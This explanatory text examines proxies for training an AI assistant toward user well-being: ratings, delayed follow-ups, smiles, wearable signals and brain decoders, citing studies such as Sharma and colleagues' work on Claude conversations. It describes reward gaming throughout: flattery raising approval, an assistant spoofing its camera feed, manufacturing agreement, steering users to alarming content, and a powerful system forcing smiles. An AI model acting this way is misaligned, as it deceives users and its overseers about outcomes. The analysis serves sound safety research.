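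These experiments are good evidence that approval can rise as judgement gets worse, but they did not measure mood. Being told you are right is probably pleasant, so the higher ratings may have reflected real enjoyment. If the company only wants the man to enjoy his evenings, flattery could achieve that. But it becomes a way to game the ratings if the target includes his relationship with his sister, which may suffer if he never apologizes to her.

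Cheng and colleagues also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. It is also uncertain whether everyone in the live chat should have apologized, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). They recorded people's intentions after one conversation, not what happened to the relationships.

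### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern among people using Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They studied what they call disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a message to an ex that the user sends word for word.

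To estimate how common such conversations are, the researchers had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To see how people rated them, the researchers used a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Of those ratings, 79.8 percent were positive, and the table compares flagged conversations with that baseline. The table's frequencies come from Anthropic's published summary.

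| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, in ordinary use | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

People who sent a message Claude had drafted sometimes came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". Their drop in approval is partly a result of the method, since the classifier looked for expressions of regret. The people who came to believe something false are more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings, because most of them kept believing it and kept giving good ratings.

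A company that looked only at approval figures could miss a problem. The monthly share of positive ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025, while the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also increased. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why the latter share grew. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings. The rise in approval may just reflect better models.

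The study has other limits. People choose whether to leave a rating, and may do so mostly after very good or very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The classifier made mistakes, though it was usually within one severity level of human judges. A conversation with potential for harm may not have caused any, and users often asked for exactly what they got.

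The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the preference model would select. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Selecting replies with this model therefore neither strongly encouraged disempowerment nor protected against it.

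In one example, a tired user with a report to finish asks the assistant to decide what to do next. Both replies tell the user to eat first. The preference model scored the reply that issued instructions at 0.838 and the one that ended by asking what seemed doable at −0.139. The researchers' grader rated the first reply as disempowering, but a hungry person with a deadline might reasonably prefer it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes rated otherwise identical advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase such as "you know best".

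### Asking later

People may approve of advice that they later regret, so the company could wait before asking whether they are satisfied. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. The provider would measure success by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the person's own goals, using voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. Users could also choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and could overrule it when it disagreed.

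One example is a person who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, so the person approves of it each time. But over several weeks, the same answer can keep them from facing the situation. This would only show up if they were asked about the whole period.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this target makes it hard to work out which of many actions caused a later result, a problem known as credit assignment. If the man reports in March that he is glad he took up chess, hundreds of the AI's remarks since January may have contributed to this, along with his health and his neighbours. A thumbs up arrives within seconds and refers to something specific. Training therefore tends to follow the thumbs up even when the later report is closer to the goal.

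One of their suggestions is to train a second model to forecast the eventual outcome from a conversation so far, and to reward each remark for changing the forecast. Suppose the model first predicts that the man will rate his month 6 out of 10. After three remarks the forecast moves to 7, then 5, then 8, so the remarks earn +1, −2 and +3. When his actual rating arrives, a last reward corrects the forecast. If he gives a 7, that reward is −1, and the total is:

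1 − 2 + 3 − 1 = 1 = actual rating − first forecast

The forecasts only spread the reward over the remarks, and the assistant cannot change the first forecast, so it still does best over the whole month by raising the actual rating. This no longer holds if the company skips the follow-up to save time and trains on the forecast alone, because the forecast then becomes another proxy. The method also does not help to decide what the follow-up should ask, as Anderson and colleagues point out.

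Some signals are easier to collect, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider another person's point of view, but somebody would have to check that they predict better outcomes. Comparing whole conversations by how much regret followed is more direct but takes more work. Anderson and colleagues also take seriously the objections that follow-ups are noisy, threaten privacy and could become paternalistic. They answer that participation should be voluntary, and that companies already shape people's lives by optimizing for engagement without measuring the results.

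However, a delayed report is still a self-report, and the delay gives the assistant more time to influence it. It could spend the month lowering the man's hopes or persuading him that every choice was for the best. Most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Asking about regret would therefore probably miss a quarrel someone still believes was justified, though it would identify a message they wish they had never sent.

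### What only the person can report

A person's report is the only direct testimony about how their life feels to them, even though it can be distorted in many ways. A designer who measured smiles or brain activity instead would still rely on reports indirectly. Researchers linked particular smiles and patterns of brain activity to conscious pleasure in people largely because people said they were enjoying themselves at the time. If every instrument indicated that someone was content but they said they were miserable, it would be more reasonable to doubt the instruments than to tell them they were wrong.

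Self-reports can also reveal feelings that behaviour doesn't. In the TikTok experiments, people's dislike of the grey, silent version showed in their ratings but not in their effort. Even the evidence against ratings depends heavily on what people say. For example, researchers know that some users regretted sending Claude's messages because they told Claude.

This authority covers how the man feels, but not why he feels that way or whether his sister has forgiven him. His answers are also more reliable if someone other than the assistant asks the question, at times the assistant can't choose, and if a low score has no bad consequences for him. The company should also compare him with people who started using the assistant when he did, since ratings can fall over a month even if the conversations are as good as before.

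## Using facial expressions as the target

A camera can follow the man's face all evening without interrupting him to ask how he feels, so a company might prefer smiles to ratings. The idea of rewarding a machine for human smiles goes back at least to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he looked for a way to keep AI safe once it became far more intelligent than people. He distrusted fixed laws of robot behaviour because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. He proposed instead that machines be made to feel unconditional love for all humans.

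Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines as a source of reward, so that the more powerful machines would be more likely to repeat whatever made people happy. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to count those predictions as rewards.

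Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 8 and one has a happiness of 2. The average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because she values each child and gives her energy to the children who need it.

### The argument about tiny smiling faces

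Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI safety, objected that a machine could collect Hibbard's reward without making anyone happy. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes two of Yudkowsky's examples from a mailing list. The machine could give people a drug that makes them look euphoric, or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. Yudkowsky later changed the mannequins to microscopic smiley faces that fill the galaxy.

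Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world rather than pursue immediate signals. It would learn that lasting happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with misery. As an example, he said that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

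Hibbard's example may work against him. He cares about his wife, and he can tell from her voice how she is. A machine rewarded for the sound itself has no such reason to prefer her to the recording, and a better model of the world would only make it better at producing the sound.

The argument resumed three years later. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) predicted that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes facial expressions more accurately than any human. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) added that Yudkowsky's example contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face.

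Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell them apart, but replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) that noticing a difference between two things does not settle which of them counts. The Mona Lisa is obviously not a living woman, but whether she counts as smiling depends on why someone wants to know. Labelled examples don't fully settle it either. Yudkowsky makes this point about large images in *Magical Categories*, but it also holds for images of four pixels. If each pixel is black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. After people have labelled ten of the pictures, 64 of those ways still fit every label. They differ only on the six unlabelled pictures, and which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalizes.

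He is right about the logic, though the practical risk depends on how a system generalizes. Today's image models are trained on far more than a set of labelled faces and would usually tell a smiley from a smiling person, but a determined search can still find pictures they misclassify.

Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the machine identifies human smiles perfectly. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile. This is a causal Goodhart effect, and early testing would not reveal it because, as Yudkowsky pointed out earlier in the 2006 exchange, a weak machine never does the thing that people would need to correct.

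By then Hibbard had already revised the design. The machine would keep learning what happiness looks like and use people's agreement to check whether it was right. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then manufacture signs of agreement.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes a different fault in his proposal, which is that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, but called it moot. The fault he conceded is the more realistic one for the man's assistant, since an assistant can start to lower someone's expectations with words alone.

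### What a smile shows about feeling

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued mostly about what a machine would do with smiles and said little about how well an ordinary smile indicates happiness. The smiling muscle responds mainly to clearly pleasant things. The frowning muscle usually tightens at unpleasant pictures and relaxes below its resting level at pleasant ones, so it can register mild feelings that produce no smile. But people also frown when they concentrate, so a camera tracking a chess player's brow might record his concentration as dislike of the game.

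Many researchers once hoped that a third muscle, the one around the eye, would separate real smiles from polite ones. In a Duchenne smile, this muscle also contracts, raising the cheeks and wrinkling the skin at the corners of the eyes. But *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), points out that people can make this smile on purpose when they are not happy.

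This is possible because two systems control the face. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) describes patients with brain damage who can smile when a doctor asks them to but not when something pleases them, and others who can smile when pleased but not when asked. In most people the two systems work together, so few expressions purely reflect feeling.

This is why a newborn's or a rat's reaction to sugar, as in the taste reactivity test, is better evidence of liking than a dinner guest's smile. A guest may smile at a terrible soup out of politeness, which doesn't affect how newborns or rats react. Nobody knows of a comparable reflex to a good conversation, so the company can't use this kind of evidence there.

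Social smiles depend heavily on who is there. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match and presumably felt good. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. So the man who lives alone may enjoy a joke from his assistant without smiling.

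### How often expressions and feelings coincide

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. They draw on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, which covered happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 19 percent of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32.

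A later analysis by the same team gave similar figures. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when they required the full expression and 0.23 when they accepted part of it. The intensity of the expression and the intensity of the reported emotion had a correlation of 0.30. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

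In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They consider the association substantial because it is up to one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in the field.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings influence faces, which is what matters for a theory of emotion. But differences in reported feeling account for only about 9 percent of the variation in expression, so the correlation is little help to someone who has to judge how one man feels from his face on one evening.

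Other researchers find closer links in favourable conditions. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) analysed secret recordings of Japanese participants watching emotional films, and found that particular facial movements corresponded to the emotions they reported. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reports that, in research on the computer tutor MetaTutor, face-reading software matched students' own reports 75.6 percent of the time, with 84 percent for happiness and 7 percent for surprise. The happiness figure is the most encouraging one for Hibbard's idea, but the researchers had grouped similar emotions together, and the match rate can be high partly by chance if one emotion is common.

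These averages don't include how often people show an expression without the feeling. A designer needs that figure just as much, but Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report it. Suppose the man's evening has 100 moments, he enjoys 40 of them, and he smiles in 8 of those 40. If he also smiles in 6 of the other 60, then 57 percent of his smiles coincide with enjoyment. If he smiles in 12 of the other 60, the figure drops to 40 percent, and the company would do just as well by picking moments at random. In both cases, the camera misses 32 of the 40 moments he enjoyed.

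Face-reading software adds further errors. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program with a trained human coder. The two agreed well enough for only 10 of the program's 25 movement scores to be usable, including the smile but not the lowered brow. The study had only one human coder, so some of the mismatches may have been the coder's errors.

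### How smiles and enjoyment separate under pressure

An assistant can get polite smiles without being optimized for them. The man may smile when it greets him by name, as he would at a neighbour, and he may copy an animated face that smiles at him. These smiles do little harm if their frequency doesn't depend much on what the assistant does. But once training begins, an assistant that greets him six times an evening will outscore one that greets him once.

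Smiles become even less informative when someone's job depends on them. Suppose the company sells its smile score to a hotel, which uses it to rank its receptionists. Within a week, the receptionists would learn to smile at the camera, raising the score without the AI having to search for a way to do so. People already hide anger at a boss behind a smile, as Dawel and colleagues mention, and a score gives them another reason to. The staff's measured happiness may rise just as they begin to resent the camera.

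A system that chooses content can raise the score with sincere smiles and still choose badly, because some pleasures show on the face much more than others. Manokara and colleagues asked 163 young Dutch speakers to sit alone and tell a camera about times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. They then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely. Smiling was distinctive of only eight of the emotions, including amusement, excitement and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Nine others, including gratitude, hope, pride and interest, had other distinctive movements, such as raised eyebrows or a turn of the head. Admiration, awe and three others had no distinctive movement that the software could detect.

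The eight emotions that went with smiling were mostly lively ones that people feel as something happens. An assistant that maximizes smiles would therefore tend to offer jokes, surprises and stories about other people's blunders. It would have little reason to play the man music that he listens to with a serious face and remembers for a week. The differences between emotions were small, and the participants were recalling events rather than living through them, so this prediction needs to be checked. A designer could do that by asking the man the next day which parts of the evening he was glad of.

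If the system has still more freedom, it can act on the face directly. The mildest way is to ask the man to smile for a photograph every ten minutes. *A meta-analysis of the facial feedback literature* (2019) combined 286 results from 138 studies that manipulated people's facial movements and measured how they felt. The movements affected people's feelings only slightly, so the score could reach its maximum while the man's mood barely changed.

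An assistant with access to its own camera feed could replace the feed with a stored picture of the man laughing. This is a software version of Yudkowsky's tiny faces, and it doesn't require superintelligence. The company can block it by denying the assistant access to the recording. It is harder to stop a sufficiently powerful system from using drugs or electrical stimulation of the facial muscles, because both produce real smiles on the right person's face.

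### What European law forbids

The hotel's scheme would probably be illegal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in force since February 2, 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act makes no exception for employees or students who consent.

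The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover a program that judges mood from written text alone. The Act also distinguishes between detecting an obvious smile and using it to infer an emotion. A hotel that counted smiles only as a standard of service might argue that it inferred nothing, but that argument would be hard to make if it called the result a happiness score. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the grounds that such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalize poorly. Barrett and colleagues found much the same weaknesses in the science.

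The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, so the company could still read the man's face in his living room. The Act classes emotion recognition outside those settings as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027. The Act separately requires whoever runs an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

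## Using heart rate, skin conductance and wearable signals as the target

The man can smile at his assistant out of politeness, but he can't make his palms sweat at will. A company might therefore hope that his watch shows how he feels in the evenings more reliably than the camera does. Most of the watch's signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch becomes more active as the body prepares for action, and its parasympathetic branch dominates during rest.

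| Signal | What drives it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart, and parasympathetic nerves slow it down | Exercise, caffeine, fever, heart medicines |
| Heart-rate variability | Mainly parasympathetic nerves, which slow the heart slightly with each breath out | Breathing rate, posture, age |
| Skin conductance | Sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands, and sweat conducts electricity | Hot rooms, movement, a loose sensor |
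| Skin temperature | Sympathetic nerves narrow blood vessels in the skin, which cools it | The weather, clothing |
| Movement | Muscles, mostly under deliberate control | Housework, a bus ride |
| Sleep | An estimate based on stillness and heart rate | Lying awake without moving |

Heart-rate variability is the least familiar of these. It describes how much the time between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. According to *Associations Between Positive Affect and Heart Rate Variability*, one common measure, RMSSD, is particularly sensitive to parasympathetic activity. Suppose four successive gaps between the man's heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The changes are 50, −60 and 50, so:

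RMSSD = √((50² + 60² + 50²) / 3) ≈ 54 milliseconds

If every gap lasted 820 milliseconds, his heart rate would be the same 73 beats a minute, but his RMSSD would be zero.

### Why delight can look like fear

Psychologists often describe feelings by their arousal and their valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are.

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Fear, anger | Delight, excitement |
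| Low arousal | Boredom, sadness | Contentment, relief |

Bodily signals are better at separating the rows of this grid than the columns. If the man leaps from his chair, his heart speeds up whether his team has scored or a pan has caught fire. *Effectiveness of the level of personal relevance of visual autobiographical stimuli* explains that skin conductance likewise follows the strength of an emotion, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. In the bottom row, *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* reports that parasympathetic activity predominates in relief and contentment, but also in sadness, when people feel there is nothing they can do. Quiet boredom probably produces similar signals, although a bored person can also be restless.

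Several studies have linked high heart-rate variability to greater well-being. But *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, which recorded people's heartbeats during the day for a week, found that they felt happier and more enthusiastic when the sympathetic nervous system seemed to dominate. When they were upright and inactive, enthusiasm went with lower variability. This could be consistent with the earlier studies if people with high variability tend to be happier in general, but anyone's variability falls in moments of excitement. In that case, a company might have some success using variability to compare users, but an assistant that used it to compare one person's evenings would steer that person away from exciting ones.

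### What hundreds of laboratory studies found

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands et al., 2018) combined 202 studies in which researchers tried to make adults feel a particular emotion and recorded their bodies' responses. The table gives the average change from baseline in standard deviations. Diastolic blood pressure is the lower number in a blood pressure reading.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Brief skin conductance response | Diastolic blood pressure |
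|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| Fear | +0.49 | +0.61 | +0.14 |
| Anger | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| Neutral | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.21 |

If heart rates have a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, happiness adds about three beats and fear about five. Methamphetamine added 21 in the effort experiment. The estimates are too imprecise to separate the two emotions, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.13 to 0.52 standard deviations for happiness and 0.23 to 0.76 for fear. Blood pressure rose about as much in happiness as in anger, although some researchers have suggested that it might help show whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

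Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. Siegel and colleagues attribute 34 percent of the variation in heart-rate results for happiness, and 83 percent for fear, to real differences between studies rather than chance. Unpublished null results may also have inflated the averages. When the researchers modelled severe publication bias, the overall effect for happiness fell from 0.32 to 0.18.

A combination of signals might still identify an emotion that no single signal can. Siegel and colleagues trained a program to sort results into five emotions and a neutral category, and it was right 31.5 percent of the time. Random guessing among six equally common categories would be right 17 percent of the time, but anger accounted for well over a third of the measurements in the database, so always guessing anger might have done as well. The test was harsh in some ways. The program worked with study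 averages instead of individual recordings, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values because few studies recorded every signal.

Researchers disagree about why the results vary so much. On the classical view, each emotion has its own bodily pattern, but laboratory films and pictures may provoke emotions too weak to show it. Siegel and colleagues argue that no such pattern exists, because the autonomic nervous system supports whatever a person is about to do, and an angry person may shout, cry or freeze. The company doesn't have to settle this, because even if strong emotions do have distinct patterns, a chat on the sofa will rarely provoke anything stronger than a film would.

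Pleasant emotions are also hard to tell apart by their bodily signals. *Autonomic Nervous System Activity During Positive Emotions* (2022) combined 686 results from 120 articles, covering 6,546 participants and 11 emotions, including amusement, awe, contentment, pride and craving. The emotions produced either no increase in autonomic activity or a weak, highly variable one. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* notes that the analysis could not distinguish these emotions by their bodily responses. Craving is much closer to wanting than to liking, so a company has little reason to expect a watch to show whether the man is enjoying something or longing for it.

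### A smartwatch compared with students' own reports

Emotions produced in a laboratory are brief and often mild, so a designer also needs evidence from daily life. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) reports on 781 students in the Netherlands who wore a Garmin watch for about three months. The students rated how stressed and tired they felt four times a day on a seven-point scale, and each morning they rated how well they had slept.

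The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart-rate variability and activity. It also gives a "body battery" score, meant to show how much energy the wearer has left. The researchers compared each student's reports with their own watch data, mostly from the half hour around each survey.

| Self-report | Watch measure | Standardized association within a person |
|---|---|---|
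| Feeling stressed | Stress score | 0.026 |
| Feeling tired | Body battery | −0.082 |
| Having slept well | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |

Each extra point of reported stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch. If a student went from no stress to feeling very stressed, the watch score would rise by about 3 points out of 100. Measuring in the evening instead of the morning added about 23 points. For a substantial number of students the association was negative, and in one of the study's four cohorts the average association was zero. Varying the time window from 15 minutes to four hours made little difference.

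One likely reason is that the score measures arousal, so a student at a party and a student before an exam may get the same number. The watch may also respond to strain that people don't feel. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which stress scores from the same watch model rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

Garmin's formula, which is secret, may be partly at fault. About 57 percent of the scores were 25 or lower, with a cluster at exactly 25, the highest score that the watch labels as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin wanted to avoid telling customers too often that they were stressed. A company that trained its assistant on this score would rely on a formula that it could not inspect and that may have been designed with customer satisfaction in mind.

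The self-reports were imperfect too. The students answered a single question about stress, and most reported little, with an average of 2.4 out of 7. The study had also excluded people with moderate or severe depression. A group with more variation in stress might show a stronger link, but the link would have to be many times stronger for the watch to replace the question.

The watch data matched the students' reports much better for sleep. Each extra point of reported sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep. Even this association is modest, partly because the students rated how well they had slept, while the watch recorded how long.

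### Why a classifier can fail outside the laboratory

The company could ignore Garmin's score and train its own classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories such as happy and unhappy. The classifier might do very well in the laboratory for reasons that don't apply in the man's living room. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* notes that researchers usually choose the emotions first, then select films, music or scenarios that separate them as clearly as possible. An ordinary evening has long stretches that fit none of the categories, but the classifier will still assign them to one.

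If a study uses only a few films, the classifier may learn to recognize something other than the emotion. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, found that people's bodily states clustered to some extent by emotion, but the participants were older adults who watched a few short clips in a fixed order. If the funny clip always comes last, a classifier could score well by detecting how long someone has been sitting still.

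The people studied may also differ from the AI's users. *Psychophysiology of positive and negative emotions* describes a fairly large set of recordings, 1,157 cases from seven experiments, but the undergraduates in its first experiments were about 21 or 22 on average. Other studies are much smaller, such as *HRV-Based Recognition of Complex Emotions*, where the statistical tests involved nine people, who varied so much that one type of sadness had no detectable average effect.

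Suppose the classifier learned from people whose hearts beat 60 times a minute at rest and 75 when they were delighted. It would classify a user with a resting rate of 75 as delighted all day. A beta-blocker, which slows the heart, could make a delighted user look calm, and two cups of coffee could make a calm user look delighted. Measuring each person's baseline helps with differences in resting rate, but coffee and climbing stairs still change a person's heart rate from hour to hour.

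The company also has to label which recordings show happiness so that the classifier can learn from them. If it uses people's ratings as labels, a perfect classifier would only reproduce those ratings, including their faults. If it uses the emotion each film was supposed to cause, it will label a person as happy even if they found the comedy tedious.

### What an assistant would do for each score

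In this example, with invented scores out of 10, the assistant has five ways to fill the man's evening.

| Activity | Enjoyment | Arousal | Classifier's happiness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively quiz | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Favourite music | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Alarming news | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Dull film | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading tongue-twisters aloud | 4 | 7 | 9 |

An assistant that maximizes physiological arousal chooses alarming news for its user. With more freedom, it might start arguments, suggest more coffee or wake the user at night. It could also send more notifications, because a cue that makes someone want something can raise their arousal before they have enjoyed anything.

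If the company rewards low arousal instead, the assistant chooses the dull film. It might also talk him out of a walk, or out of ringing his sister in case the call upsets him. Aiming for the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem either. With a target of 6, the assistant would choose the quiz, but mild worry about a gas bill could produce the same reading.

The classifier gives its highest score to the tongue-twisters. This might happen if its training data came from people laughing at comedies, because laughter breaks up breathing and breathing alters the rhythm of the heart. Reading aloud in bursts could produce a similar heart rhythm. A company that tested the classifier only on more comedies would never see this mistake, but an assistant that tried many activities might find it by accident and keep choosing tongue-twisters.

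Heart-rate variability is even easier to game. Breathing slowly, at about six breaths a minute, usually raises it within a few minutes. The man may find one breathing exercise relaxing, but an assistant that maximizes variability would have no reason to suggest only one.

### Where wearable signals help

Bodily signals still have some advantages. A watch can record for hours without interrupting the man, and he would find it hard to fake a skin conductance response out of kindness to his assistant. But this only protects the company from a measure distorted by his politeness. The assistant can still influence the readings, because what it says and suggests can affect his body.

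The recordings also have gaps. In the Garmin study, a typical student was missing 42 percent of the watch's stress data, compared with 33 percent of the answers about stress. Some gaps arose because the watch gives no usable score during exercise.

The signals seem most useful for noticing strain and poor sleep. If the assistant keeps a user talking until one in the morning, he may rate it highly and visit more often while sleeping less. The company could compare his sleep with that of similar users whose assistant ends conversations at eleven. It should treat the result as a warning and not as a reward, because a watch can mistake lying still for sleep, and an assistant rewarded for sleep might just persuade him to stay in bed.

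A change in arousal can also help the company decide when to ask a question. Eiko Fried, a researcher on the Garmin study, argues in Leiden University's summary (2025) that wearable data become much more informative alongside self-reports. If the man's heart rate jumps while he is sitting down, the watch can prompt him to say whether the moment was pleasant, which his pulse doesn't show.

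## Using brain activity as the target

The man's brain activity presumably differs between pleasant and unpleasant moments, since his brain produces both feelings. His pulse doesn't show whether a moment was pleasant. His smile, his rating and his return the next evening all come later, and politeness, memory or habit can alter them. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) add in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* that people are not always good at judging their own emotional states. A brain measure might therefore correct a mistaken report.

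No instrument records pleasure itself. A scanner records a change in the blood. Researchers then infer that neurons became more active, that this activity belonged to a pleasure reaction, and that the person consciously felt the pleasure.

The inference from brain activity to conscious feeling is the hardest to check. Graham (2018), in *Can they Feel?*, discusses patients who are awake but don't respond to anything. When researchers gave 15 of them strong electrical stimulation to a nerve in the arm, activity reached the midbrain, the thalamus and the first cortical area to process touch, but spread no further, so the researchers thought it unlikely that the patients felt pain. Other patients with this diagnosis are aware, and some have answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining a game of tennis. For those who can't answer even in this way, Graham treats activity in the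 brain network for the unpleasantness of pain as good evidence of suffering, but accepts that only a person's own report could verify it.

### What each kind of recording can resolve

| Method | What it records | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | A few millimetres, or hundreds of thousands of neurons | Several seconds | The user has to lie still in a scanner |
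| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Centimetres, mostly near the surface | Milliseconds | It barely detects deep structures such as the nucleus accumbens |
| Implanted electrodes | Single neurons or small groups | Less than a millimetre | Milliseconds | Surgery, and coverage of only a few sites |

Even perfect spatial resolution would not be enough for fMRI to identify liking, because fMRI does not measure dopamine or opioids. Both can act at the same hotspot, where opioids increase liking and dopamine does not. PET can track opioid receptors, but a scan takes far too long to show which of the assistant's jokes worked.

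### Inferring a feeling from an active region

Reverse inference means concluding that someone is in a mental state because a brain region associated with that state is active. Its weakness is that other states may activate the same region. Suppose the man enjoys 40 percent of his evening, and a region is active in 80 percent of the moments he enjoys and 20 percent of the others. When the region is active, the chance that he is enjoying himself is:

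(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73 percent

Now suppose the company rewards the assistant for activating the region, and the assistant finds tactics that activate it without causing pleasure. If the region becomes active in 80 percent of the unenjoyable moments too, the chance that a moment is enjoyable when the region is active falls to 40 percent, the same as without the scan. So a reverse inference that was sound before training can fail afterwards.

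Many brain regions respond to several states. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (2026) found that the brain's smell areas and the lower part of the prefrontal cortex carried information about how pleasant a smell was. Most of these regions also carried information about the smell's salience, which is high for both delicious and disgusting smells. In rats, the same site can even produce opposite responses in different surroundings. Berridge and Kringelbach describe injections into the nucleus accumbens that made rats eat eagerly in a quiet, familiar room. In a bright room with loud music, injections at many of the same sites produced fear.

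The best human candidate they identify is a patch of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Its response to a food declines as people get full and enjoy the food less. The food itself hasn't changed, so the region can't be responding only to sweetness. But people can lose large parts of the prefrontal cortex and keep most of their pleasures. One patient whose brain damage included this region described "a strong feeling of happiness" at playing games with the researchers. The region may therefore track pleasure without being needed to produce it.

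### Decoders trained on what people report

A decoder looks for a pattern of activity across many brain regions instead of relying on one. Researchers record people's brain activity during various experiences, collect ratings of those experiences, and train the decoder to match patterns to ratings. The important test is whether the decoder works on new people and new experiences.

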